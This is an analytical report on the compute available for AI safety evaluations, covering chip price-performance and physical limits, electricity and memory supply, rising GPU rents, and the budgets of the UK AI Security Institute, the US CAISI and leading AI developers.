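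One way round this is to keep data in SRAM, memory built into the processor itself. Nvidia has added chips from Groq, which designs them this way, to its 2026 line-up. A rack of 256 Groq chips can read its memory at 40,000 TB a second, about 70 times as fast as the rack of 72 GB200s in the previous section. But the Groq rack holds only 128 GB, so storing just the parameters of Kimi K2.6 would take about four racks.

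SRAM has also been hard to shrink. TSMC's last two process changes increased SRAM density by only 6% and 11%, though the company expects a 28% increase from A14.

### Specialised designs

Ho and colleagues estimate how much of a chip does something other than arithmetic. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. They assume that at least a third of these serve 16-bit arithmetic, or about 50,000 per operation. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs only about 4,800. If the transistors serving 16-bit arithmetic were all used for bare multipliers, the chip could therefore do about ten times as many of these operations.

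No useful chip could achieve all of that improvement, because a chip also has to fetch numbers and select which operations to perform on them. Nvidia has also made some of the improvement already. TSMC makes Blackwell with nearly the same process as the H100, so most of Blackwell's advantage in performance per dollar must come from design, packaging and pricing.

Further specialisation makes a chip useful for fewer tasks. Nvidia is developing a separate version of Rubin for scientific simulations, due in 2028, which suggests that one design no longer suits both scientists and AI companies. A chip designed closely around today's language models could also be poorly suited to the models of 2036.

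### The energy floor

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a way of building circuits in which a transistor stores a small electric charge and loses it as heat when it switches. There is a minimum to this loss. Landauer's principle holds that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. Real transistors need at least 10 to 100 times as much, because otherwise random heat would flip them.

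Ho and colleagues add the energy of charging the wires between transistors. Their formula for the energy of one operation on 4-bit numbers is

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is for the transistors and the second for the wires. They estimate how far engineers could push each quantity:

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3×10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer's minimum plus a margin for reliability |
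| N, transistors switched (and wires charged) per operation | 30 to 3,000 | a bare 4-bit multiplier, up to one with ten times the circuitry |
| C, wire capacitance per metre | 2×10⁻¹¹ to 2×10⁻¹⁰ F | a tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| L, wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | five times the spacing of transistors |
| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | about 0.7 V today |

When every quantity is set to the geometric midpoint of its range, the transistors and the wires each use about 5×10⁻¹⁷ joules. The researchers sampled repeatedly from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7×10¹⁵ operations per joule. After adjusting for numerical precision, that is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

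The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5 either way, so the limit could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency kept growing 40% a year from the H100's launch in 2022, chips would reach the low figure around 2033, the central estimate around 2038 and the high figure around 2043. The limit could therefore stop progress before 2036, but chips would more likely reach it a few years later.

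The estimate is based on the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out the much larger amount of energy needed to read main memory, so a language model would run into limits sooner. It also doesn't apply to optical or analogue chips, chips that compute inside their memory, or reversible circuits, which recover most of their charge instead of losing it as heat. These designs might improve beyond the estimate, but none appears in the plans above as a replacement for ordinary arithmetic units. With a lead time of five to seven years, they seem unlikely to do much of the world's AI work by 2036.

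### How earlier forecasts have done

In *Predicting GPU Performance* (Epoch AI, 2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu made the most detailed forecast of GPU speed. Using data on 1,948 GPUs, they found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all past progress. They extended both trends until transistors reached a minimum size, most likely between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, and cores could not be made from fewer transistors. In their model, progress stops between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32-bit arithmetic without matrix units.

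Chips released since then have fit the forecast. On the same measure, Nvidia rates the H100 at 6.7×10¹³ FLOP/s and the GB200 at 8×10¹³. The RTX 5090, a gaming chip from 2025, is just inside the predicted range at about 1.05×10¹⁴. But the GB200 also does 10¹⁶ operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Designers had moved to a kind of arithmetic that the forecast didn't cover, so it was little help in predicting how fast AI chips would become.

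The predicted dates also rest on a weak assumption. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used the length in a process's name as a stand-in for transistor size because the two had moved together in the past. At the current pace, TSMC's names would reach 0.7 nanometres around 2033, but real transistors will be only slightly smaller then than they are now. The model also leaves out stacking and doesn't treat heat separately.

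The forecast is even less useful for prices. It gives a limit of 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, but one such chip would perform roughly that many FLOP over three years, so the calculation seems to leave out the chip's price. At $26,000 per chip, the limit would be about 4×10¹⁷ to 4×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. In the comments on *Predicting GPU performance*, a copy of the forecast on the forum LessWrong, the authors explain that they wanted to forecast price-performance but found prices too hard to estimate.

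Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, the study of 470 GPUs, concluded that a price-performance doubling time below two years or above three was implausible given its data. For the next generation of chips, from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI later estimated a doubling time of 1.7 years. The two studies measure performance differently, but anyone who had planned on the older range would have underestimated the improvement.

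Forecasts of physical limits have also failed. In the early 2000s, an industry roadmap predicted that leaking current would soon account for most of a processor's power use. Manufacturers then changed the shape of the transistor, and by 2014 one study put leakage at less than 2% of a processor's energy use. This is a reason to expect that engineers will find a way around today's obstacles too, although Landauer's minimum, unlike leakage, is a law of physics rather than an engineering problem.

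*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, projects that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers could train frontier models with about 1,000 times the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4. It adds that growth in training compute might slow in the 2030s because of rising costs or smaller hardware gains. The projection combines higher spending with better chips, so it doesn't directly show how much price-performance will improve.

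### Three cases for price-performance

The cases below cover 2026 to 2036 and use Epoch AI's measure, which excludes gains from lower-precision arithmetic. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic would therefore add a one-time gain of up to 2x.

| Case | Growth per year | Ten-year multiple | Closest past rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.2 times | about 6 | a little below the best-value GPUs of 2006–2021 (1.26) |
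| Middle | 1.37 times | about 23 | AI chips of 2010–2023 (1.39) |
| Fast | 1.49 times | about 54 | AI chips sold in 2023–2025 (1.49) |

Two contributions to compute per dollar are fairly easy to estimate. Denser transistors could increase it by a factor of about 2 in ten years if wafer prices stay flat. Lower profit margins could give another factor of 2. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a chip that costs $25 to make sells for $100. At a margin of 50%, the same chip would sell for $50. Any further improvement has to come from better design and packaging.

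In the slow case, Nvidia keeps its margin, transistors improve at the pace TSMC has announced, and stacking works but stays expensive. Improvements in chip design have to contribute only a factor of 3, though they would have to contribute more if wafers or memory became more expensive. This case relies only on technology that companies are already developing.

The middle case requires about a sixfold improvement from chip design, even if competition from Google and others cuts Nvidia's margin to 50%. Ho and colleagues found room for a tenfold improvement in the H100, but part of that has already been used, and the middle case would use most of it. Manufacturers would also have to solve the warping problem, make stacking cheap by the early 2030s, and develop successors to A12 that improve at least as much as A14 does.

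In the fast case, design would have to contribute a factor of more than 13 after the same fall in margins. Design has room for only a tenfold improvement, so the fast case would require something new, such as much cheaper wafers or chips that compute inside their memory. AI companies would also have to keep buying enough chips to pay for a new generation every year or two.

Electricity would also limit the fast case. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years costs about a tenth as much as buying it. If chips became 54 times cheaper for the same performance but energy efficiency grew only 18% a year, the combined cost of chips and electricity would fall about 29-fold. For the combined cost to fall nearly 54-fold, efficiency would have to keep growing about 40% a year. At that rate, chips in 2036 would be about 110 times as efficient as the H100, which is more than half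 the central estimate of the physical limit.

The middle case matches the long record best, but the physical estimates suggest that its rate of growth will be harder to achieve than in the past. Growth therefore seems most likely to fall between the slow and middle cases, and the fast case looks like an upper bound unless a new technology arrives by about 2030.

If memory bandwidth keeps improving more slowly than performance, all three cases are too optimistic for evaluations in which the model mostly generates text. At the rate bandwidth per dollar fell behind performance per dollar between the H100 and the GB300, a 54-fold gain in performance per dollar would come with only a 7-fold gain in bandwidth per dollar.

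## How electricity and chip supply limit the total amount of compute

The world's total compute depends on how good chips are, how many chips factories can make, and how many chips data centres can power. A single evaluation uses a tiny share of the total, but scarcity still affects evaluators because chips cost more to rent and developers have more profitable uses for them.

### Power times efficiency

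A chip's computing speed is the power it draws multiplied by its energy efficiency. The same is true of all the world's AI chips together, so

growth in total compute = growth in power available × growth in energy efficiency

where each growth rate is a yearly multiple. The leading AI chips have become about 40% more efficient each year, a multiple of 1.4. If the power available to them doubles every year, total compute grows 2.8-fold. If power grows by 15% a year, compute grows 1.6-fold.

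| Power per year | Efficiency per year | Compute per year | Compute over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| doubles | up 40% | 2.8 times | about 30,000 times |
| up 15% | up 40% | 1.6 times | about 120 times |
| up 15% | up 18% | 1.4 times | about 21 times |

The yearly doubling in the first row can't continue for ten years. AI data centres needed roughly 20 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2026, and all the world's power stations produce about 3,500 GW on average, so demand would reach the whole supply in less than eight years. The last row uses the 18% improvement that TSMC's announced manufacturing processes imply, and shows how much depends on chips continuing to become more efficient.

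Epoch AI's data on chip sales provide a check on this relation. AI chips sold in the third quarter of 2024 totaled about 1.3 million H100-equivalents and had a combined rated power of 1.06 GW. (This excludes an older Amazon product line with no listed power.) A year later, the figures were 3.9 million and 2.12 GW. Power doubled and efficiency rose by about 50%, so the compute sold tripled.

That 50% will be hard to repeat. Nvidia's B300 does only about 1.26 times as many 8-bit operations per watt as the H100. Much of the rest came from Google's newer TPUs and from falling sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had slowed down so it could sell it in China. Gains over longer periods have been smaller. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the largest systems grew about 2.5-fold a year while their power needs doubled, which implies that efficiency improved about 25%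 a year. If those trends continued, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 GW.

### How much power AI uses

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total rated power of the AI chips it had counted at over 10 GW. Servers, networks and cooling roughly double that, to about 20 GW. In July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* said AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use.

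The largest data centres now need about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has about 1.1 GW of power capacity and the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that it cost $35 billion. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, expects no site to be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis until the second half of 2027. This pause in growth matters more for training than for evaluation, because a training run needs its chips to exchange results constantly, while an evaluator can spread independent attempts over many sites.

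The 15% growth rate in the table matches a projection by the International Energy Agency (IEA). In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the agency estimated that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 (an average of 47 GW) and would use about 945 in 2030 (108 GW). These figures include ordinary servers. The IEA projected that electricity use by servers with AI chips would grow about 30% a year. If efficiency also rose 40% a year, total AI compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year.

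The projection already looks low. It implies data centres will need an extra 10 GW a year on average, but AI chips sold at the late 2025 rate would add as much as 17 GW a year, including servers and cooling. Chips don't run at full power all the time, which could account for much of the difference, but chip sales have kept growing since late 2025.

### Why a data centre can wait years for power

A company can build a data centre in a year or two, but connecting it to the grid often takes longer. A site that needs 1 GW uses as much electricity as a large city, and the grid has to deliver it on the hottest afternoon of the year, even if a major line fails. Before approving a connection, the grid operator simulates such cases to find which lines and transformers would overload. Someone then has to get permits for the upgrades, pay for them and build them. The IEA estimates that a new transmission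 line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and it found that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

The queue adds to the delay. Developers often apply in several places for the same project because they don't know which grid will connect them first. The grid operator has to study each application, and when one is withdrawn, the operator may have to redo the studies for those behind it. By the end of 2025, large users had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, for more than 200 GW, while its record demand was about 85 GW. Most of those projects will probably never be built, but ERCOT can't easily tell which ones will be.

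Some companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines or engines. This can bring a data centre into operation years earlier, but it requires a gas pipeline, air pollution permits and spare generators. Turbines are also scarce, and SemiAnalysis listed them in early 2026 among the products whose prices had jumped because of AI demand. On-site generation therefore eases the limit on power but doesn't remove it, because companies may have to wait for turbines instead.

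Data centres can also connect sooner if they agree to use less power when supply is short. Grids have spare capacity for most of the year, and reducing use for a few hours at peak times may be enough to avoid an upgrade. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires large new users to let the operator cut their supply in an emergency. Evaluations would suit this arrangement better than chatbots would, because an evaluator can pause an attempt and resume it later.

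Delays and cancellations make it difficult to know how much planned capacity will be built. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, says in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* that companies have announced many projects and then cancelled them or built much less. Arcee, a smaller AI company, lost a deal for computing capacity when its partner's data centre fell behind schedule.

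### Packaging and memory

An AI chip needs three scarce inputs: processor silicon, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Most AI chips use CoWoS, a TSMC packaging process that places the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon. This layer carries far more wires than an ordinary circuit board could, so the processor can read its memory quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025.

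Packaging and memory are tighter limits than silicon because AI already uses nearly all of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor silicon. AI companies could in principle triple their silicon, to about 36% of the supply, by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. Taking all the remaining packaging capacity would give them only about 11% more, and any further increase would require TSMC to build new production lines.

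SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that TSMC's 3-nanometre factories were also short of capacity, and phone makers often reserve their share well in advance.

Memory is the most expensive of these inputs. Its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15% (Somala, 2026, *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*). The four designers' spending on high-bandwidth memory grew 2.7-fold, from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. New computing capacity grew by the same factor, so memory became no cheaper per unit of compute.

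The memory shortage limits compute more by restricting how many chips Nvidia can make than by raising their price. If memory prices rose by half, the cost of a chip's components would rise by about 32%. With a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia could pass on that cost by raising its prices about 8%.

Ordinary server memory has also become more expensive. By SemiAnalysis' estimates, contract prices in early 2026 were heading for four to five times their level a year before. Server makers then raised prices by much more than their costs had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects because they no longer expected to earn enough. These delays and cancellations kept some chips off the rental market even though factories could have supplied them.

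Companies that rent out chips expect the shortage to last. Marc Boroditsky, the chief revenue officer of the cloud company Nebius, said in October that he expected its 2027 capacity to sell out and 2028 to be similar, as 고 reports in *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다*. Nebius benefits if customers and investors believe this. But memory and packaging plants take years to build, so a large increase in supply by 2028 would have to come mostly from factories already under construction.

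### How fast the supply is growing

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing capacity by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. Because these two figures are based on assumed delays, they can't show whether a lack of electricity was keeping chips in warehouses.

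Epoch AI has published two different growth rates for computing capacity, both fitted to quarterly sales. The first is 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, and Epoch AI headlined it as growth in total capacity. The second, from October 2026, is about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI described it as growth in new capacity.

The difference comes mainly from the period covered. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived just after the first version of ChatGPT. One year of sixfold growth and two of 2.5-fold growth average out at

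(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3

a year. The lower rate is the better guide to the next few years, because the surge of 2023 started from a very small base.

When growth in chip sales slows, total capacity keeps growing faster than sales for a while. In 2025, capacity tripled while sales grew 2.7-fold. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year from 2026 on, capacity would grow 2.7-fold in 2026, from 20 million to about 53 million H100-equivalents, and its growth would then approach 2.5-fold a year.

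Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI found that the evidence isn't statistically significant. Its data also end before Nvidia recorded any Rubin sales, so the apparent slowdown could just be a gap between chip generations.

If total AI compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency improved 40% a year, AI would need about 80% more power every year. Starting from 20 GW, it would need about 200 GW after four years, nearly twice what the IEA projected for all data centres in 2030. Electricity is therefore likely to slow this growth before the end of the decade, even if chip production keeps up.

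A lack of money could slow the growth of compute before electricity or chip supply does. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow the difference, but only while lenders believe that the data centres will earn enough to repay the loans.

### Supply against demand

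In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people might want. It assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, were running the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. For each batch of requests, it calculated how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on moving data, and used the longer time to estimate the speed. It then adjusted the results to match measured performance.

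The chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on the length of the input for each request. Epoch AI projected that this supply would grow 3.4-fold a year.

Demand is harder to estimate. The number of tokens that Google processes had grown about tenfold in a year, and so had an estimate of the total for all providers. Epoch AI also looked at companies that use AI heavily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converted to about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend $300 a day, enough to buy about 25 times as many output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If all the software engineers who use AI daily used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

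The table shows how long demand would take to catch up with supply if both kept growing at these rates. The times are calculated from Epoch AI's figures and counted from early 2026.

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Supply per second | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | under 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | already short |

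Long agent runs become scarce first, and evaluators increasingly need them. But the range is too wide to tell when a shortage would begin. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain because it doesn't know the size of the models that generate today's tokens or whether small models account for most of the growth. The comparison also understates supply by counting only 40% of the world's computing capacity, and understates demand by counting only software engineers. It isn't clear which omission is larger.

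### What happened to rents

Chip rents rose in 2026, as they should if demand is outgrowing supply. Between January and autumn, rents rose by 160% for Nvidia's H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Ornn figures reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, so this is good evidence that working chips of any age were scarce.

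The rise wasn't steady. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which also uses Ornn's data, reports that rents for most chips fell in the first quarter and began to recover in April and May. At one point, rents for the H100 and B200 were about 23% below their January level. But SemiAnalysis found that prices for one-year H100 contracts rose throughout the quarter. The two may have measured different parts of the market, since large customers reserve capacity by contract, while short rentals depend on what is left over.

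Short-term prices can also change quickly. Ornn's H100 rental price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Nebius then raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from the start of October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

The rise in rents gives a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate. If demand grows tenfold in a year while supply grows 3.4-fold, rents must rise until buyers give up about two thirds of what they would have bought at the old price. If each 1% increase in rent cut demand by 1%, rents would need to rise about 2.9-fold in a year. If it cut demand by only 0.5%, they would need to rise almost ninefold. H200 and B200 rents more than doubled in about nine months, which fits the first case. No chip's rent rose nearly fast enough to fit the second, even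 though SemiAnalysis thinks buyers have hardly reacted to price so far. Demand for large models at a fixed price has therefore probably grown less than tenfold a year.

Rents also rose for reasons other than demand, such as the cost of memory, and they could fall again. Until late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to keep dropping as Blackwell chips arrived. Shares in companies that rent out chips fell sharply in autumn 2026 because investors worried about the companies' debts. If AI revenue disappointed, these companies would still own their chips and have to rent them out for whatever they could get until the chips wore out.

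### Whether efficiency will ease the shortage

Efficiency gains could close most of the gap between supply and demand. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a fixed level of AI performance about threefold a year. If the same chips can do three times as much useful work each year, 3.4-fold growth in capacity produces about tenfold growth in useful output, enough to match the growth in tokens. Epoch AI similarly expects everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models that soon match today's best, while the largest models go to people who can pay for them.

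The calculation is too simple because it treats demand as independent of efficiency. Some of the tenfold growth in tokens happened because models became cheaper and better, and further efficiency gains could attract new uses that take up the freed capacity. Most rents were higher in autumn 2026 than in spring even though token prices had fallen, which suggests that efficiency hadn't yet caught up with demand.

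Even if greater efficiency eases the shortage for most users, it will help evaluators less. A company can answer its customers' questions with a small model once that model is good enough, but a safety programme still has to test the most capable models and needs the long agent runs that use the most memory.

### How scarcity reaches evaluators

The example in the first section used about 12 megawatt-hours, as much as 20 GW of AI data centres use in about two seconds. A shortage of power therefore affects evaluators only indirectly, by making each chip-hour more valuable to other buyers.

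Those buyers are growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the total grew threefold, their share would double in about two and a half years. They rent most of their chips from the same cloud companies that other customers use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. They can also sign multi-year contracts and pay in advance, which makes them much more attractive customers than an outside evaluator who needs a few hundred chips for two weeks.

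Short rentals are also more expensive. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that contracts of three to six months earn a cloud company about $40 million a year per megawatt, compared with $9.7 million to $18.7 million for five-year contracts. Part of the gap may exist because the five-year contracts were signed before rents rose. But short rentals of individual chips also carry a premium. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's prepaid blocks of H100 time at $5.97 an hour, more than twice that month's market price of $2.74. At Amazon's price, the example in the first section would cost about $50,000 instead of $21,000.

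A listed price also doesn't guarantee that chips are available. SemiAnalysis explains that cloud companies change their hourly prices only occasionally, so when demand rises, they usually run out of chips before they raise the price. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the companies it asked had none. An evaluator who needed a thousand chips for a single day to finish a test before a deadline would have had little chance of getting them.

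Developers don't face this problem with their own models, but scarcity makes their tests more costly too. When rents double, a developer gives up twice as much income by running a test, even if it signed its contract at the old price. Teams inside companies already compete fiercely for chips. Hindustan Times reports that Google cut the compute of a team led by Noam Shazeer, a researcher it had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, in favour of another project. A safety team without a product to sell could find it even harder to keep its share.

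The shortage means higher token prices or tighter usage limits for outside evaluators of closed models. Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at busy times and offered incentives to use its models at quieter times. Evaluators don't need immediate answers, so they could benefit from such offers if their access to the model lasts long enough for them to wait for quiet hours.

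## How much compute safety evaluators can pay for

Some safety programmes can get far more compute than others. A developer already has more chips than its tests need and only has to decide how many to spare. A government institute spends most of its yearly budget on staff, and an outside evaluator often relies on free access from the company whose model it is testing.

### The UK institute and its supercomputers

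The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year (roughly $85 million), more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It has tested more than 30 models, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, the government department that runs it.

The £1.5 billion pays for machines that the institute shares with other researchers, and is separate from the institute's own budget. Part of it is for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh that the government has yet to deliver. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, lists the machines running in April 2026. Isambard-AI in Bristol had about 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn in Cambridge had about 1,024 Intel chips, the same numbers as in July 2025.

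Isambard-AI's chips are from the same generation as the H100. If each does about as much arithmetic as an H100, the whole machine could finish the first section's 8,300 H100-hour example in about an hour and a half. Renting as many H100s as Isambard-AI has chips would cost about $119 million a year at $2.50 an hour each, more than the institute's entire budget. The institute has to share the machine, but even a tenth of the machine's time would be worth about $12 million a year.

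However, the institute rarely has the parameters of closed models, so Isambard-AI is mainly useful for testing open-weight models, running judge models and researching safeguards. Tests of the strongest closed models usually run on the developer's own systems, under access agreements between the institute and the major companies. The institute's priority on public machines therefore does little to ease the main limit on those tests.

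The government plans to expand the AI Research Resource, the programme that includes both clusters, twentyfold by 2030. Counted from its launch in 2025, the programme would grow about 1.8-fold a year. If the world's AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year over the same five years, it would grow nearly 100-fold in total, and the programme's share would fall to about a fifth of what it was.

### What Congress has given CAISI

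The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most budget documents use the old name.

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, and the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million. Comparisons with the UK differ because only some include the loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes it and finds that the UK institute has almost six times as much money. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026)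 leaves it out and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the UK institute's.

For fiscal 2027, the president asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million but to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*).

A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in an appropriations act.

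The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources say he withdrew it because a House rule bars such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million.

Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law now funds the government, largely at 2026 levels, until 11 December. CAISI therefore still has about $10 million a year, and the two years covered by the loan are over.

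CAISI could still get larger sums. In November, Senate Republicans proposed $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, but that doesn't settle how much CAISI would get. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte still hopes to pass a bill from the summer that would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. He has until 3 January, when a new Congress begins and unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and several of them supported more money for CAISI in committee or signed on to bills to provide it.

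### How much of a public budget goes on compute

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A limited version costing $26 million a year could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models. An "equipped" version costing $84 million could run more tests more often and do the rest of the work in the plan. To match the UK's spending as a share of the government budget, the US would need to give CAISI $850 million.

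Most of the estimated cost is for people, at about $350,000 per technical post including overheads. The institute adds 10% of the cost of staff and overheads for contracts and grants, and 8% for compute. Compute therefore makes up 8/118 of the total, or 6.8%. The table applies that share to each budget under discussion.

| CAISI budget | Total per year | Compute at 6.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | $10 million | $0.7 million |
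| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | $1.4 million |
| Limited version | $26 million | $1.8 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $28 million | $1.9 million |
| Equipped version | $84 million | $5.7 million |
| Obernolte's proposal | $100 million | $6.8 million |

The current compute budget wouldn't cover the $880,000 it costs, at the list prices in the section on costs, to rule out a single behaviour at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The equipped version could pay for that test on six behaviours if it ran nothing else. Free access from developers would allow more tests for the same money.

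The 8% is a planning assumption, not a record of what evaluators spend. The Institute for Progress consulted people at leading evaluation organisations, but it tied compute to staff size and not to the number of tokens the tests would use. It also expects tests to run for many years before they need major updates, but AISI's cyber tests are already largely too easy for the best models. If CAISI has to keep moving to longer tasks, each employee will need more compute, and 8% will probably be too little.

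A centre could hire fewer people and buy more compute. Cutting ten posts from the equipped version would free $3.5 million, enough to raise its compute budget by about 60%. But the centre needs staff to find the setup that gets the most out of each model. It also needs them to read long transcripts to tell whether a model failed or the task was broken, and more runs would produce more transcripts to read.

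Skilled staff are also hard to find. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. At $350,000 a post, CAISI's entire $10 million would pay for about 28 people. With that budget, it would probably run short of people before compute, at least when testing models it can use for free.

### What developers have

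Epoch AI has estimated how much computing capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025, including for research, training and inference (running finished models for customers).

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
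| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies also use chips for other products, and Google rents some out. The estimate for OpenAI is better supported because OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity, which tripled from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW during 2024 and then reached 1.9 GW by the end of 2025.

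OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. That is about $5.7 million an hour, as much as the equipped version of CAISI would spend on compute in a year.

None of the five companies is known to publish the share of its compute that goes to safety testing. The closest figure is Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's compute in 2025, about half for research and training and half for inference. Safety testing could be part of the research and training half, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that half it uses.

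It is easier to estimate how much testing a developer could do if it wanted to. Ruling out 50 behaviours at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 15 trillion tokens if each behaviour needed its own attempts. For the hypothetical model in the first section, that is about 4.2 million H100-hours, which OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could supply in under two and a half hours. One percent of that capacity would be more than three times the size of Isambard-AI.

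A real programme would need more than this, because developers test several versions of each model and some tasks use far more than 10 million tokens per attempt. Even so, a developer's safety tests are probably limited by how many chips its managers will take away from training and paying customers, rather than by how many chips it has.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known promise to reserve compute for safety was for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

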